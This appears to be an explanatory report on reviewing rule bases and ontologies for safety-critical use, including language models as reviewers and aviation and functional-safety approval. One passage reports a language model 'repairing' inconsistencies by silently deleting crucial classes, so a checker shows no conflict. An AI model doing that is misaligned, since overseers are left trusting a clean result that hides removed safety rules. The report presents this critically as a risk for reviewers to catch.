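The lead-test case shows why a review of changes should start from an automatic list of everything that changed. If the engineer did open the wrong rule, a reviewer who checked only the rule the engineer meant to edit would have missed the fault. An anomaly checker could also have caught it if it treated a condition with no values as false, because it could then have detected that the rule would never fire.

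### What monitoring can and cannot find

Monitoring works best on sudden changes. Wright and colleagues describe a hospital that lost its connection to an outside service for advice on medical imaging. Nobody complained during the four days without alerts, but an automatic monitor detected that daily alerts had fallen from over 1,000 to zero.

Smaller changes are harder to separate from normal variation. Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts, which flag unusual values, such as a count more than three standard deviations from the average. Where the charts could be used, they flagged 18 of the 19 alerts that an expert had found suspicious, but also 44 that the expert had considered normal. Only about 29% of the flagged alerts were therefore ones the expert suspected, and most of the expert's suspicions were not confirmed as malfunctions. A hospital that relies on such charts needs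 staff with time to investigate many harmless changes.

User comments can reveal faults even when the number of alerts stays steady. One alert recommended blood tests for patients using cyclosporine, which are necessary when the drug is used to prevent organ rejection but not when it is used to treat dry eyes. The hospital corrected the rule after a clinician commented, "cyclosporine is eye drops!" But users usually comment on alerts they see, so their comments are little help with alerts that never appear.

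### What experts recommend, and whether it works

Wright and colleagues based their first recommendations on the four Brigham cases. They recommended that someone other than the author test each rule, and that staff retest existing rules in the live system after rule changes and major upgrades. People who change codes should tell the people who maintain the rules, they wrote, preferably with software that lists every affected rule. They also recommended that hospitals monitor both their alerts and any outside services. In the later collection of 68 cases, they also recommended design reviews, flowcharts and teams from several disciplines to prevent design errors.

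The Delphi panel that Wright and colleagues convened produced the broader list of 47 practices. The candidates came from the literature, interviews and earlier research, and the panel reached agreement over two rounds. The practices cover the design, building, testing, deployment, monitoring and governance of rules. According to the panel, the most robust processes require a data warehouse, a central store of records for analysis. The experts also asked how hospitals and software vendors should share responsibility.

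For drug lists, Wright and colleagues suggest searching for value sets that contain both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and a form that doesn't, since such lists are often wrong. They also recommend an automatic notice whenever an existing drug becomes available by a new route. The first check could have found the timolol eye drops, and the second could have provided the information that instead came by chance from a Facebook advertisement.

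None of these studies compares failure rates at hospitals that follow the recommendations with rates at hospitals that don't. The recommendations rest on expert agreement and plausible links to past failures. Brigham and Women's already had advanced tools and processes for managing its rules, yet two of its alerts failed for more than two years.

Simply comparing how many malfunctions hospitals report would be misleading, because hospitals that monitor their alerts carefully will find more malfunctions. Researchers would need to search every hospital's records in the same way, before and after it adopted the practices. They would also need to test the rules with known patients, because the alert history alone would not reveal rules that had been wrong from the start.

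## Can language models act as reviewers?

Rereading old rules whenever a drug code or a list changed would have exposed several of the hospital failures, but few hospitals have the staff for that. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to follow instructions in ordinary language, could reread every rule every night. Language models can also write knowledge models, which gives human reviewers more to check.

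### Putting an axiom into words

In 2024 Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou, in *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation*, gave ChatGPT-4 a checking task that people had done in an earlier experiment. The method has four steps:

1. Software extracts the axioms from an ontology and groups those that describe the same relation, because a fault often lies in the combination.
2. Software translates each group into plain language, such as "every airport has at least one runway".
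3. The language model receives the statement with a real example to compare it with, and chooses between "correct" and a list of named faults. Some experiments also ask for a reason.
4. The experimenters compare the answers with an expert standard.

The 30 axioms came from the Pizza Ontology, a well-known teaching example, and half of them were faulty. ChatGPT-4 judged each axiom in three notations and got 92% of the 90 answers right, about the same as the average person. It flagged every faulty axiom, though it sometimes named the wrong fault, and it wrongly flagged sound axioms in three of 45 judgements. Its accuracy was 97% with the better of two plain-language versions and 87% with Turtle, a formal notation.

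These scores are out of date, and they were probably too high even at the time, because the Pizza Ontology is so widely used in teaching that ChatGPT-4's training data very likely included it. In a separate test of modelling skill, ChatGPT-4 repeatedly failed a question about pet owners because it overlooked people with no pets. A careless paraphrase that overlooks airports with no runways makes the same mistake. ChatGPT-4 had also rated itself an expert on every question of a self-assessment, so a language model's confidence is poor evidence of its skill.

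### A harder test, with more false alarms

*Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models* (Tsaneva, Herwanto et al., accepted by the journal *Semantic Web* in 2026) used 82 axioms that students had written on subjects such as films, fashion and law. Each came with the student's statement of what it should mean, such as "A wedding is attended by at least one guest." If the student attaches the restriction to guests instead of weddings, the axiom means that every guest attends at least one wedding. Both versions are logically consistent, so a reasoner would accept either.

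Two experts judged each axiom separately and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 26 faulty axioms. The team kept the collection offline so that it would not end up in training data.

| Language model | Faulty axioms flagged (of 26) | Sound axioms flagged (of 56) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 8 | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 23 | 22 | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | 21 | 71% |
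| Llama 3.3 | 17 | 24 | 60% |

Accuracy is a bad guide here, since a program that called every axiom sound would score 68%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 have the same accuracy, but GPT-4o missed 16 faults and DeepSeek V3 missed three. DeepSeek V3's results are therefore far more useful for a safety review, even though nearly half of its alarms were false. All four language models date from 2024 or early 2025 and current ones are much stronger, so the table is more useful for learning how to read such results than for predicting how current models would perform.

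The team also told each language model what kind of fault an axiom had and asked for an explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned 92% of the points. Llama 3.3 described the fault's consequences completely in only 11 of 29 cases and wrongly in nine, yet it misused technical vocabulary in just one. Tsaneva and colleagues warn that correct terminology can make flawed reasoning look expert, especially to beginners, and a pilot reading an explanation of an ontology axiom would be much like a beginner.

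### Testing competency questions

*Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell if an ontology can answer a competency question. The model receives the question, a short description of the ontology's purpose and the ontology itself. It returns "yes" or "no" with a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching knowledge graphs, that should retrieve the answer.

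The right answer to 86% of the test's 1,393 questions was "yes", so the team used macro-F1, a score that gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.66, o3-mini 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.48, while random guessing scored 0.43. But language models had written most of the ontologies. On the 57 questions about human-written ontologies from European projects, o1-preview scored 0.46 and guessing scored 0.41. Fifty-seven questions are too few for a precise comparison, but reviewers of a human-written safety model should not rely on the higher overall score.

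A language model can also write the questions. The *VSPO* team trained one to write questions that expose the mismatches between written definitions and axioms that reasoners miss. For the airport adviser, one such question would be "Is an airport with a 1,950 m runway suitable?", because the definition and the axiom would give different answers. People still have to check the questions, and the team admits that written definitions in real ontologies are often sparser and vaguer than the ones it used. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues, 2025) compared questions from engineers, templates and language models. The language models' questions varied from model to model and generally needed refinement.

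### The study of safety-case reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one type of assurance case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases, including one for self-driving software and one for a pump that delivers pain relief.

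The reviews followed four criteria from the standard for a common safety-case notation:

- A reader can follow how the evidence supports each claim.
- The structure obeys the rules of the notation.
- The wording is complete and unambiguous.
- The argument stands up to criticism.

Some prompts gave only the criterion, some added step-by-step instructions, and some also included a worked example. Running each combination five times produced 960 reviews.

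The study had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so it cannot give a detection rate. Instead, one expert rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how well it explained itself, how free it was from invented content and how useful it was.

A language model's review can evidently be very well explained and still not help much. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but with the worked example its average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.3 for explanation and between 1.9 and 3 for usefulness. GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap.

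In the case for the pump, the goal that the design prevents too large a dose had no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both reported this, but Gemini also wrongly reported that a second goal with the same label, about too small a dose, lacked evidence. All four language models missed some unfinished goals, and none reliably listed every duplicate label, which a few lines of ordinary code would find every time.

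They also objected when the cases cited outside documents that the experimenters had not supplied. Human reviewers have the same problem when they lack the aircraft manual, and in both cases the remedy is to supply the sources.

When the language models scored the cases themselves, their agreement was close to chance, with kappa values between −0.16 and 0.15. These values probably overstate the disagreement, because the version of kappa used in the study treats scores of 2 and 3 as being as far apart as scores of 1 and 5. Even so, a review team should not use such model scores as an exit criterion.

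The lessons about missing documents, false alarms and duplicate labels probably apply to knowledge models too. The ratings transfer less easily because a safety case is mainly prose claims with evidence attached, whereas in a knowledge model the effect of rule R2 depends on R3 and on the reasoner. A language model may explain each rule well and still get the rules' combined effect wrong.

### Faults in machine-written knowledge models

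Early attempts to generate ontologies with language models needed checks for almost everything. *On the Use of Large Language Models to Generate Capability Ontologies* (2024) describes tests in which GPT and Claude generated ontologies of what machines can do. The tests covered syntax errors, contradictions, missing content and "hallucinated" elements that the task description did not support.

*Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) examines surplus elements and a less obvious fault, properties with several domains. A property's domain states what kind of thing can have that property. Suppose a language model gives "has runway" two domains, "airport" and "military base". A reader may take this to mean that something with a runway can be either one, but in standard ontology logic both domains apply, so the reasoner infers that every airport with a runway is also a military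 base.

Tsaneva and colleagues cite work on four problems with machine-written knowledge graphs: facts that do not fit the ontology's definitions, duplicate identifiers, contradictions and invalid syntax.

Automatic repair can make a knowledge model worse. *LLMs4Life* (2024) reports that a language model often corrected inconsistencies by simply leaving out crucial classes or properties. In the airport adviser, the simplest way to end the conflict between R2 and R3 is to delete R3. The checking program would then report no conflict, and the adviser would recommend closed airports without any warning. Reviewers should therefore compare the versions before and after every automatic repair, starting with whatever was removed.

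Newer language models make far fewer formal mistakes. *OntoExtend* reports almost no syntax errors when o1-preview and GPT-5 extended existing ontologies. In one ontology, many terms had no written explanation, and the models seem to have copied this omission in their additions. A team that extends a poor knowledge model with a language model may therefore get additions with the same flaws.

Correct syntax does not guarantee the right meaning. When Tsaneva and colleagues asked language models to write the 82 student axioms from scratch based on the stated intentions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 79% right. Current models would probably do better, but the remaining faults are likely to be ones that software cannot detect, such as a wrong number or a restriction on the wrong class. These studies covered ontologies and give no fault rate for safety rules like R1 to R4.

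Omissions are also hard to see in a long, tidy text. *CQ4OE* (2026) offers a benchmark that traces each missing term or axiom back to the competency question that needed it, using 118 questions from six ontologies. This works because the six existing ontologies serve as a standard, but a team writing a new knowledge model has only the questions and no such standard to compare against.

### More to read, and nobody to ask

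The amount of text may be a bigger problem for reviewers than the fault rate. Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 rules in an afternoon, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to compare each with its source. The review would take about 167 hours, or 42 working days at four hours a day, the limit that Fagan set for inspection meetings. Unnecessary rules take as long to read as necessary ones, so a team should restrict the scope before it generates anything.

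When a language model writes the rules, reviewers also lose the author's memory of why each rule is there. In the invented review meeting, the author remembered why R4 mentioned hospitals. A language model can give a reason for any rule, but the reason may have nothing to do with how the rule came about. A team can partly make up for this by having the language model copy the relevant sentence from the source beside each rule as it writes. Ordinary software can then confirm that the sentence appears in the source, and a person can compare it with the rule.

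### The case for machine reviewers

Low cost is the clearest advantage of using language models as reviewers. In the competency-question experiment, one run over all 1,393 questions cost about $851 with o1-preview (61 cents a question) and about $25 with o3-mini (2 cents a question). At these prices, a team can recheck the whole knowledge model after every change, which few teams could afford with human reviewers.

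Some evidence also suggests that language models notice things people overlook. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which people and a language model decided whether concepts were required. The model scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for the human benchmark. It disagreed with the carefully prepared human answers in 16 cases. After the original annotators reviewed these cases, the developers concluded that the model had found real oversights.

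This is encouraging, but the second review was not a fair test. The annotators read the language model's reasoning alongside each case, so a persuasive but wrong argument could have changed their minds. They also reviewed only the cases where they had disagreed with the model, which would not reveal mistakes they had both made. A better test would hide which answer came from the model and include some cases where the model and the annotators agreed.

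Language models do not get bored, but this is a weaker argument for using them as reviewers than it seems. Those that reviewed the safety cases still missed duplicate labels and sometimes did not follow the required format.

### When the author and the checker share a mistake

A second language model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or basic architecture, and between more accurate models. Using two of the most accurate models therefore does not guarantee independent reviews.

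*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automatic judge at scoring work against written criteria. Both kinds, including their more expensive versions, made errors in the same places. The experimenters could not tell whether shared training, overly literal reading or unclear criteria caused this. Some of the shared errors may instead reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models favor their own output when judging, and that adding judges helps less than their number suggests.

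None of this evidence comes from reviews of knowledge models, but invented numbers can illustrate the risk. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 rules, 100 of them faulty, and a second model finds 80% of the faults, so 20 remain. If half the faults come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the second model finds none of those 50 and 80% of the others, so 60 remain. The 40 corrections might well reassure the team, even though most of the faults are still there.

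Capture-recapture with two such checkers would not expose the problem either, because they have the same blind spots.

One simple test is to ask a language model about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If it accepts both "a 1,950 m runway is long enough" and "a 1,950 m runway is too short", at least one answer is wrong, and a reviewer can tell this without the manual. But if both the author and the checker learned a required length of 1,800 m from an old edition of the manual, their answers will be consistent, and the mistake can only be found by checking the current edition.

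### When people follow the machine

The best evidence on deference comes from the second half of the competency-question study. Lippolis and colleagues gave 19 ontology engineers 20 questions each and showed them o1-preview's answer and query for half of the questions. The suggestions were right for 70% of the questions.

| Suggestion | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 83% |
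| Wrong | 72% | 44% |
| All questions | 72% | 76% |

The four-point overall gain was not statistically significant. When shown a wrong suggestion, the engineers were right less than half the time on questions they would usually have answered correctly alone. They also rejected some correct suggestions, so they were not following them blindly. But engineers with suggestions did hardly better than o1-preview alone, which scored 75% on the same questions.

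A gain of 13 points from right suggestions and a loss of 28 from wrong ones cancel out when about 69% of the suggestions are right. If 95% were right and people reacted the same way, the net gain would be about 11 points. But people would probably check a reliable assistant less often, and so miss more of its rare mistakes.

The experiment was small. The fall in accuracy is based on about six questions, only five participants counted as experts, and the largest ontology had 567 axioms. Assistance may also have hindered learning. Accuracy rose in the second half of the session for 40% of the questions without suggestions and 15% of those with them, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

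Some mistakes came from ambiguous wording in the questions. In *When CQs Go Wrong*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' comments. One question asked which "resources" mention an organ builder. It meant documents, but some participants searched for money because similar words in several European languages can refer to finances. The word "nearby" in R4 could cause similar trouble for people and language models, so the team should agree on what such terms mean before either starts checking.

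### Ways of dividing the work

| Arrangement | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A language model flags axioms and people read only those | With DeepSeek V3, people would have read 44 of the 82 student axioms and missed 3 of 26 faults | Nobody sees what it missed |
| People decide with the machine's answer in view | Right suggestions raised accuracy by 13 points | Wrong ones lowered it by 28 |
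| People decide first, then see the machine's answer | It protects their first judgement; these studies did not test it | It saves no human time |
| One machine pass finds possible faults and a second pass or a person verifies them | Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou proposed it after the pizza experiment | Two machine passes may share mistakes |
| Ordinary software checks first, then a domain expert | *Toward a Method to Generate Capability Ontologies* (2024) proposed it for machine-written ontologies | The expert still has to read everything |

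The last arrangement has a sensible rule for automatic repair. *Toward a Method to Generate Capability Ontologies from Natural Language Descriptions* (2024) runs a syntax check, a reasoner and SHACL in turn. If an error recurs at the same step, the program stops the repair and passes the ontology to a person.

In a safety-relevant knowledge model, the third arrangement is best for any rule that could cause serious harm. The reviewer records a decision with the source open, and only then reads the language model's findings. The language model can add faults to the log but cannot remove any. For less critical rules, the first arrangement saves a lot of reading, provided people also check a random sample of what the language model passed. Three of the 38 student axioms that DeepSeek V3 did not flag were faulty, and only such a sample could have revealed them.

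A finding should also come with something that people or software can check. Lippolis and colleagues suggest running each proposed query against the ontology before anyone sees the suggestion. Reviewers then don't have to read confident explanations of queries that fail. For R1, the finding should come with the sentence from the manual that contains the figure of 2,100 m.

Finally, a team can test its own machine reviewer with planted faults, as it can with human reviewers. The faults should include wrong numbers and deleted rules. The team should also count false alarms and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the language model, since an old score is weak evidence of how well a new version performs.

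## How much does a passed review count towards safety approval?

A team that has measured how well its reviewers find faults still has to convince an outsider, usually a regulator or independent assessor, that the system is safe enough to use. Under the main safety standards, a passed design review counts as evidence but is not enough for approval by itself. In European aviation, the rules for reviewing knowledge models are still proposals.

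### What EASA has proposed

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives 3 June 2026 as the publication date of Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper. This version adds symbolic AI, which EASA also calls logic- and knowledge-based (LKB) AI.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the concept paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA does not treat every program with rules as LKB. If people wrote each rule into the code and can trace it, the program is traditional software. The airport adviser is close to this boundary. Written as four if-statements, R1 to R4 would probably come under ED-12C, the existing standard for airborne software, known in the United States as DO-178C. With the same rules in a knowledge base and a separate reasoner, the adviser would be LKB. A team should settle this with the regulator early, because it determines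 what evidence the reviewers have to produce.

Reviews are one of the verification methods in ED-12C, alongside analysis and testing. Someone other than the author must verify 30 of the 71 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 2 of the 26 for level D software, whose failure would have minor effects.

LKB assurance focuses less on the code and more on the knowledge. According to mefby, developers have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, and that the system can handle situations they did not test. They must also declare its intended operating conditions. EASA treats this declaration as a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement. For a small rule base, reviewers can often use both the declaration and the tracing.

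The table applies these aims to the adviser. The judgement about what a review can contribute is an interpretation, not EASA's.

| Aim | What a review can contribute | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct knowledge | A comparison of R1 with the manual | A way to notice new editions |
| Complete knowledge | Experts' lists of critical cases | A software search for inputs with no answer |
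| Declared conditions of use | The discovery that the scope names no aircraft type | Evidence that crews stay within the conditions |
| Useful explanations | A pilot's opinion of the wording | Trials with crews under realistic workload |
| Correct behaviour on the aircraft | Very little | Tests and timing on the real hardware |
| Safety in service | A list of what to monitor | Operating records |

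A review could therefore meet much of the first aim and part of the next three. EASA always requires a full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics, but the depth of the later work depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has. The adviser would be Level 1B because it helps people choose but leaves the decision to them.

The concept paper also proposes rewarding AI that makes flying safer overall. mefby describes this reward as a one-step reduction in the required assurance level, which EASA would never grant for the most catastrophic failures. A passed review could not justify this reduction because it contains no evidence of how often crews choose badly without the adviser.

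None of this is binding. Comments on the proposed issue closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still offers only the proposed version for download.

### The rules that exist so far cover machine learning

EASA's formal rulemaking is further along, but it leaves out knowledge models for now. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will later extend the framework to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period had closed by September 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

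Until the rules exist, a company has to negotiate approval with the regulator. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA handles early machine-learning applications through special conditions for each project, based on the concept papers. EASA initially excluded machine learning from components at the two highest assurance levels. A cockpit assistant such as Thales's would presumably need a similar agreement, though the limits might differ.

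The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also works case by case, but starts from existing methods and adds new ones only where those are clearly insufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes. Collins chose a function with low safety impact, and the FAA agreed in advance what evidence it would accept. The FAA also expects developers to trace AI decisions to requirements. That should favour a rule base with cited sources, provided someone has checked the citations.

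The joint European and American committee for ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for AI in aviation, still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a target date of 31 December (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026). The drafts have concentrated on machine learning, so the published standard may not help the adviser's developers much.

### Reviews under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which concerns systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as emergency shutdown systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, the probability of failure each time it is needed must be below one in 10 at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

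Engineers can calculate the chance that a valve or circuit will wear out, but not the chance that a rule contains a wrong number. The standard therefore deals with software faults mainly by recommending methods for each SIL. The 2010 edition treats reviews as follows.

| Level | Design review | Formal inspection | Minimum independence of the final safety assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Highly recommended | Recommended | Another person |
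| SIL 2 | Highly recommended | Recommended | Another person or department |
| SIL 3 | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Another department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Another organisation |

A team that omits a "highly recommended" method has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. Where the table gives two degrees of independence, the more independent assessor is appropriate for a new, complex or unfamiliar design, and many knowledge models will fit that description.

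The last column applies to the functional safety assessment, a judgement on whether the whole system is safe enough, not to each design review. A project could hold all its reviews internally and still need an outside organisation for the assessment. The assessor reads the review records along with test results and hazard analyses, so a record containing only signatures is of little use.

IEC 61508 has no separate method for reviewing an ontology or a rule base. Its tables of software methods give direct advice on AI only for programs that correct faults while a system is running, and the standard recommends against these programs at SIL 2 and above.

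ISO/IEC 22440, which deals specifically with functional safety and AI, should eventually fill some of this gap. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed it as a draft in June 2026. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A small rule base with a simple, well-documented reasoner looks like class I, but a large ontology whose reasoner sometimes overruns its time limit is harder to place there.

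### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so a developer cannot avoid the Act by choosing rules over machine learning. A program that decides the order in which emergency patients receive care is high-risk, for example, whether it uses rules or a neural network.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the design and its assumptions, keep logs, enable human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The provider also needs a quality management system with procedures for checking the design. A design review can be one of these procedures, and its record can go into the technical documentation. The Act doesn't prescribe Fagan's steps or any particular checklist. A system that users cannot override would still fall short of the oversight requirement, even with a good review.

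The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Aviation is largely regulated separately. Article 108 of the AI Act changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The developers of the airport adviser would therefore deal mostly with EASA, and their need for approval wouldn't depend on the AI Act's dates.

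### When an automated checker needs qualification

Qualifying a tool means showing, with documentation, that people can rely on it for a particular job. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if a safety-related activity relies on that output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. ED-12C has a similar principle for ordinary tools, so it matters little whether an anomaly checker counts as AI.

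"Fully" is a strict requirement. Suppose a checker reports that R2 conflicts with R3 and finds no other conflicts. A reviewer can verify the reported conflict by reading the two rules, but has to repeat the entire search to verify that there are no others. A person could do that by hand for four rules, but not for the 144-rule base with 49 three-valued inputs.

A team that doesn't want to claim credit for a clean result can use the checker only to add findings, while people review everything as if it had not run. This protects against a faulty tool but doesn't reduce how much reviewers have to read. If the team wants reviewers to stop looking for contradictions, it is relying on the checker and should expect to qualify it.

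Some logic solvers can print a proof of each answer for a much smaller program to check. For instance, if R2 requires an open airport, R3 requires a closed one, and no airport can be both, the proof that the two rules never conflict takes one step. The team then has to qualify the small proof checker instead of the large solver, which is less work. People still have to confirm that the solver received the right rules and exclusions, because a proof can be valid even if the translation is wrong.

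Under ED-12C, a tool that can only miss a fault faces lighter requirements than one that can put a fault into the aircraft's software. Nair Sheela and colleagues' translator turns an ontology into the program that runs on board, so it would face the stricter requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a related condition for machine learning, where developers must qualify the training environment if they claim certification credit for it.

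When a language model reviews rules, a person who reads its answer first may not verify it independently, as the experiment with o1-preview's suggestions showed. ELISA notes that the ISO/IEC 22440 draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, so more detailed guidance may follow.

### A short safety argument for the airport adviser

In a safety case, a review serves as evidence for a specific claim. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital model of UK airspace, describes the usual parts of such an argument. These include a goal claim, the context that limits it, a strategy for dividing it up, and the assumptions it rests on.

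Suppose the team has repaired the adviser. R1 now requires 2,100 m, R2 requires confirmation that the airport is open, and the airline's medical staff have agreed to drop R4. A new rule displays a warning if the weather report or the airport's status is missing. The pilot has also answered the open question from the review meeting, saying that 2,100 m applies only to dry runways.

| Part | Content |
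|---|---|
| Goal claim | The adviser never recommends a closed airport or one whose runway is shorter than the manual requires |
| Context | One aircraft type; dry runways; the crew makes the decision |
| Strategy | Show that the rules are right, that they work together and that the program follows them |
| Claim 1 | The rules match the manual |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Two reviewers separately copied the manual's wording beside each rule and found no difference |
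| Claim 2 | No combination of inputs leads to a forbidden recommendation |
| Evidence for claim 2 | A checker listed all 36 combinations, and a reviewer worked through them by hand |
| Claim 3 | The program on the aircraft follows the rules |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Tests of all 36 combinations, and of runways of 2,099 m and 2,100 m, on the real hardware |
| Assumptions | The runway lengths and closure notices are accurate; the manual is the current edition |
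| Remaining doubt | An open airport may close before the aircraft lands; a crew may use the adviser when the runway is wet |

The 36 combinations come from two possibilities for runway length, three for weather (good, bad or no report), two for fuel and three for the airport's status (open, closed or unknown). Only the combination of a long runway, good weather, enough fuel and an open airport should produce a recommendation. Because a person can check all 36, the team can fully verify the checker's output and may not need to qualify the checker.

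The design review provides nearly all the evidence for claim 1 and some for claim 2. It provides none for claim 3, since a correct rule can still run incorrectly. The three claims also depend on each other. If R1 still had 1,800 m, the adviser would recommend a runway that is too short even if the evidence for claims 2 and 3 were flawless.

Writing down the doubt gives the assessor something definite to accept or reject. In Assurance 2.0, a safety-case method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers are expected to look deliberately for reasons to doubt a claim, which are called "defeaters". Here an assessor would have good grounds to reject the argument, because the adviser gives the same recommendation in heavy rain as in sunshine, so the limit to dry runways depends entirely on the crew remembering it. The better remedy is to add the runway's condition as an input, with its own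 rule and another review.

### How far a clean result should reduce doubt

The value of a clean review depends on the chance that the reviewers would have found a dangerous fault if there was one. Call this chance d, and let p be the probability of such a fault before the review. If the reviewers find nothing, and false alarms are ignored, the new probability is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose earlier projects suggest that p is 20%.

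| Chance of finding the fault | Probability of a fault after a clean review |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 33% | 14% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

The 33% row roughly matches the unaided reviewers in the SAIC experiment, so a clean result from them would be only mildly reassuring. The 0% row describes reviewers looking for a wrong runway length without the manual. Even if they completed the review and passed the adviser, the probability of that fault would not change.

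A second clean review provides no further evidence about the runway length if the second team also lacks the manual. An assessor should therefore check what information the reviewers had before counting the reviews.

### Does a review only show that people followed a process?

Some safety engineers distrust reviews as evidence because a review record describes what people did, not how the system behaves. John McDermid made a broader version of this criticism in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), arguing that standards relied on prescribed methods without good evidence that they made software safer.

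A Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and that the independent adviser had approved it without reading the reports. This evidence comes from aircraft engineering, not knowledge models, but a reviewer could easily approve a rule base in the same way.

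A passed review is weak evidence for safety approval when its record contains only names, dates and a decision, because these describe only the review process. The evidence is stronger when the record also contains facts about the model. For example, "R1 has 2,100 m and so does the cited page" describes the rule itself, and anyone with both documents can check it. Deliberately planted faults also help, because whether reviewers find them shows how well the team's process works on this kind of model.

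Testing gives more direct evidence than review, but it can't replace review for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 realistic test cases with no failures. The team also needs the right answer for each case, from someone other than the expert who believed the 1,800 m figure was correct.

An assessor can also test the review by comparing randomly chosen rules with their sources. If 30 rules in a base of 300 differ from their sources, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about nine times in ten. This is a good way to catch reviewers who signed without reading. But if only one rule is wrong, the sample will include it just 7% of the time, so the assessor still depends on somebody having read all 300.
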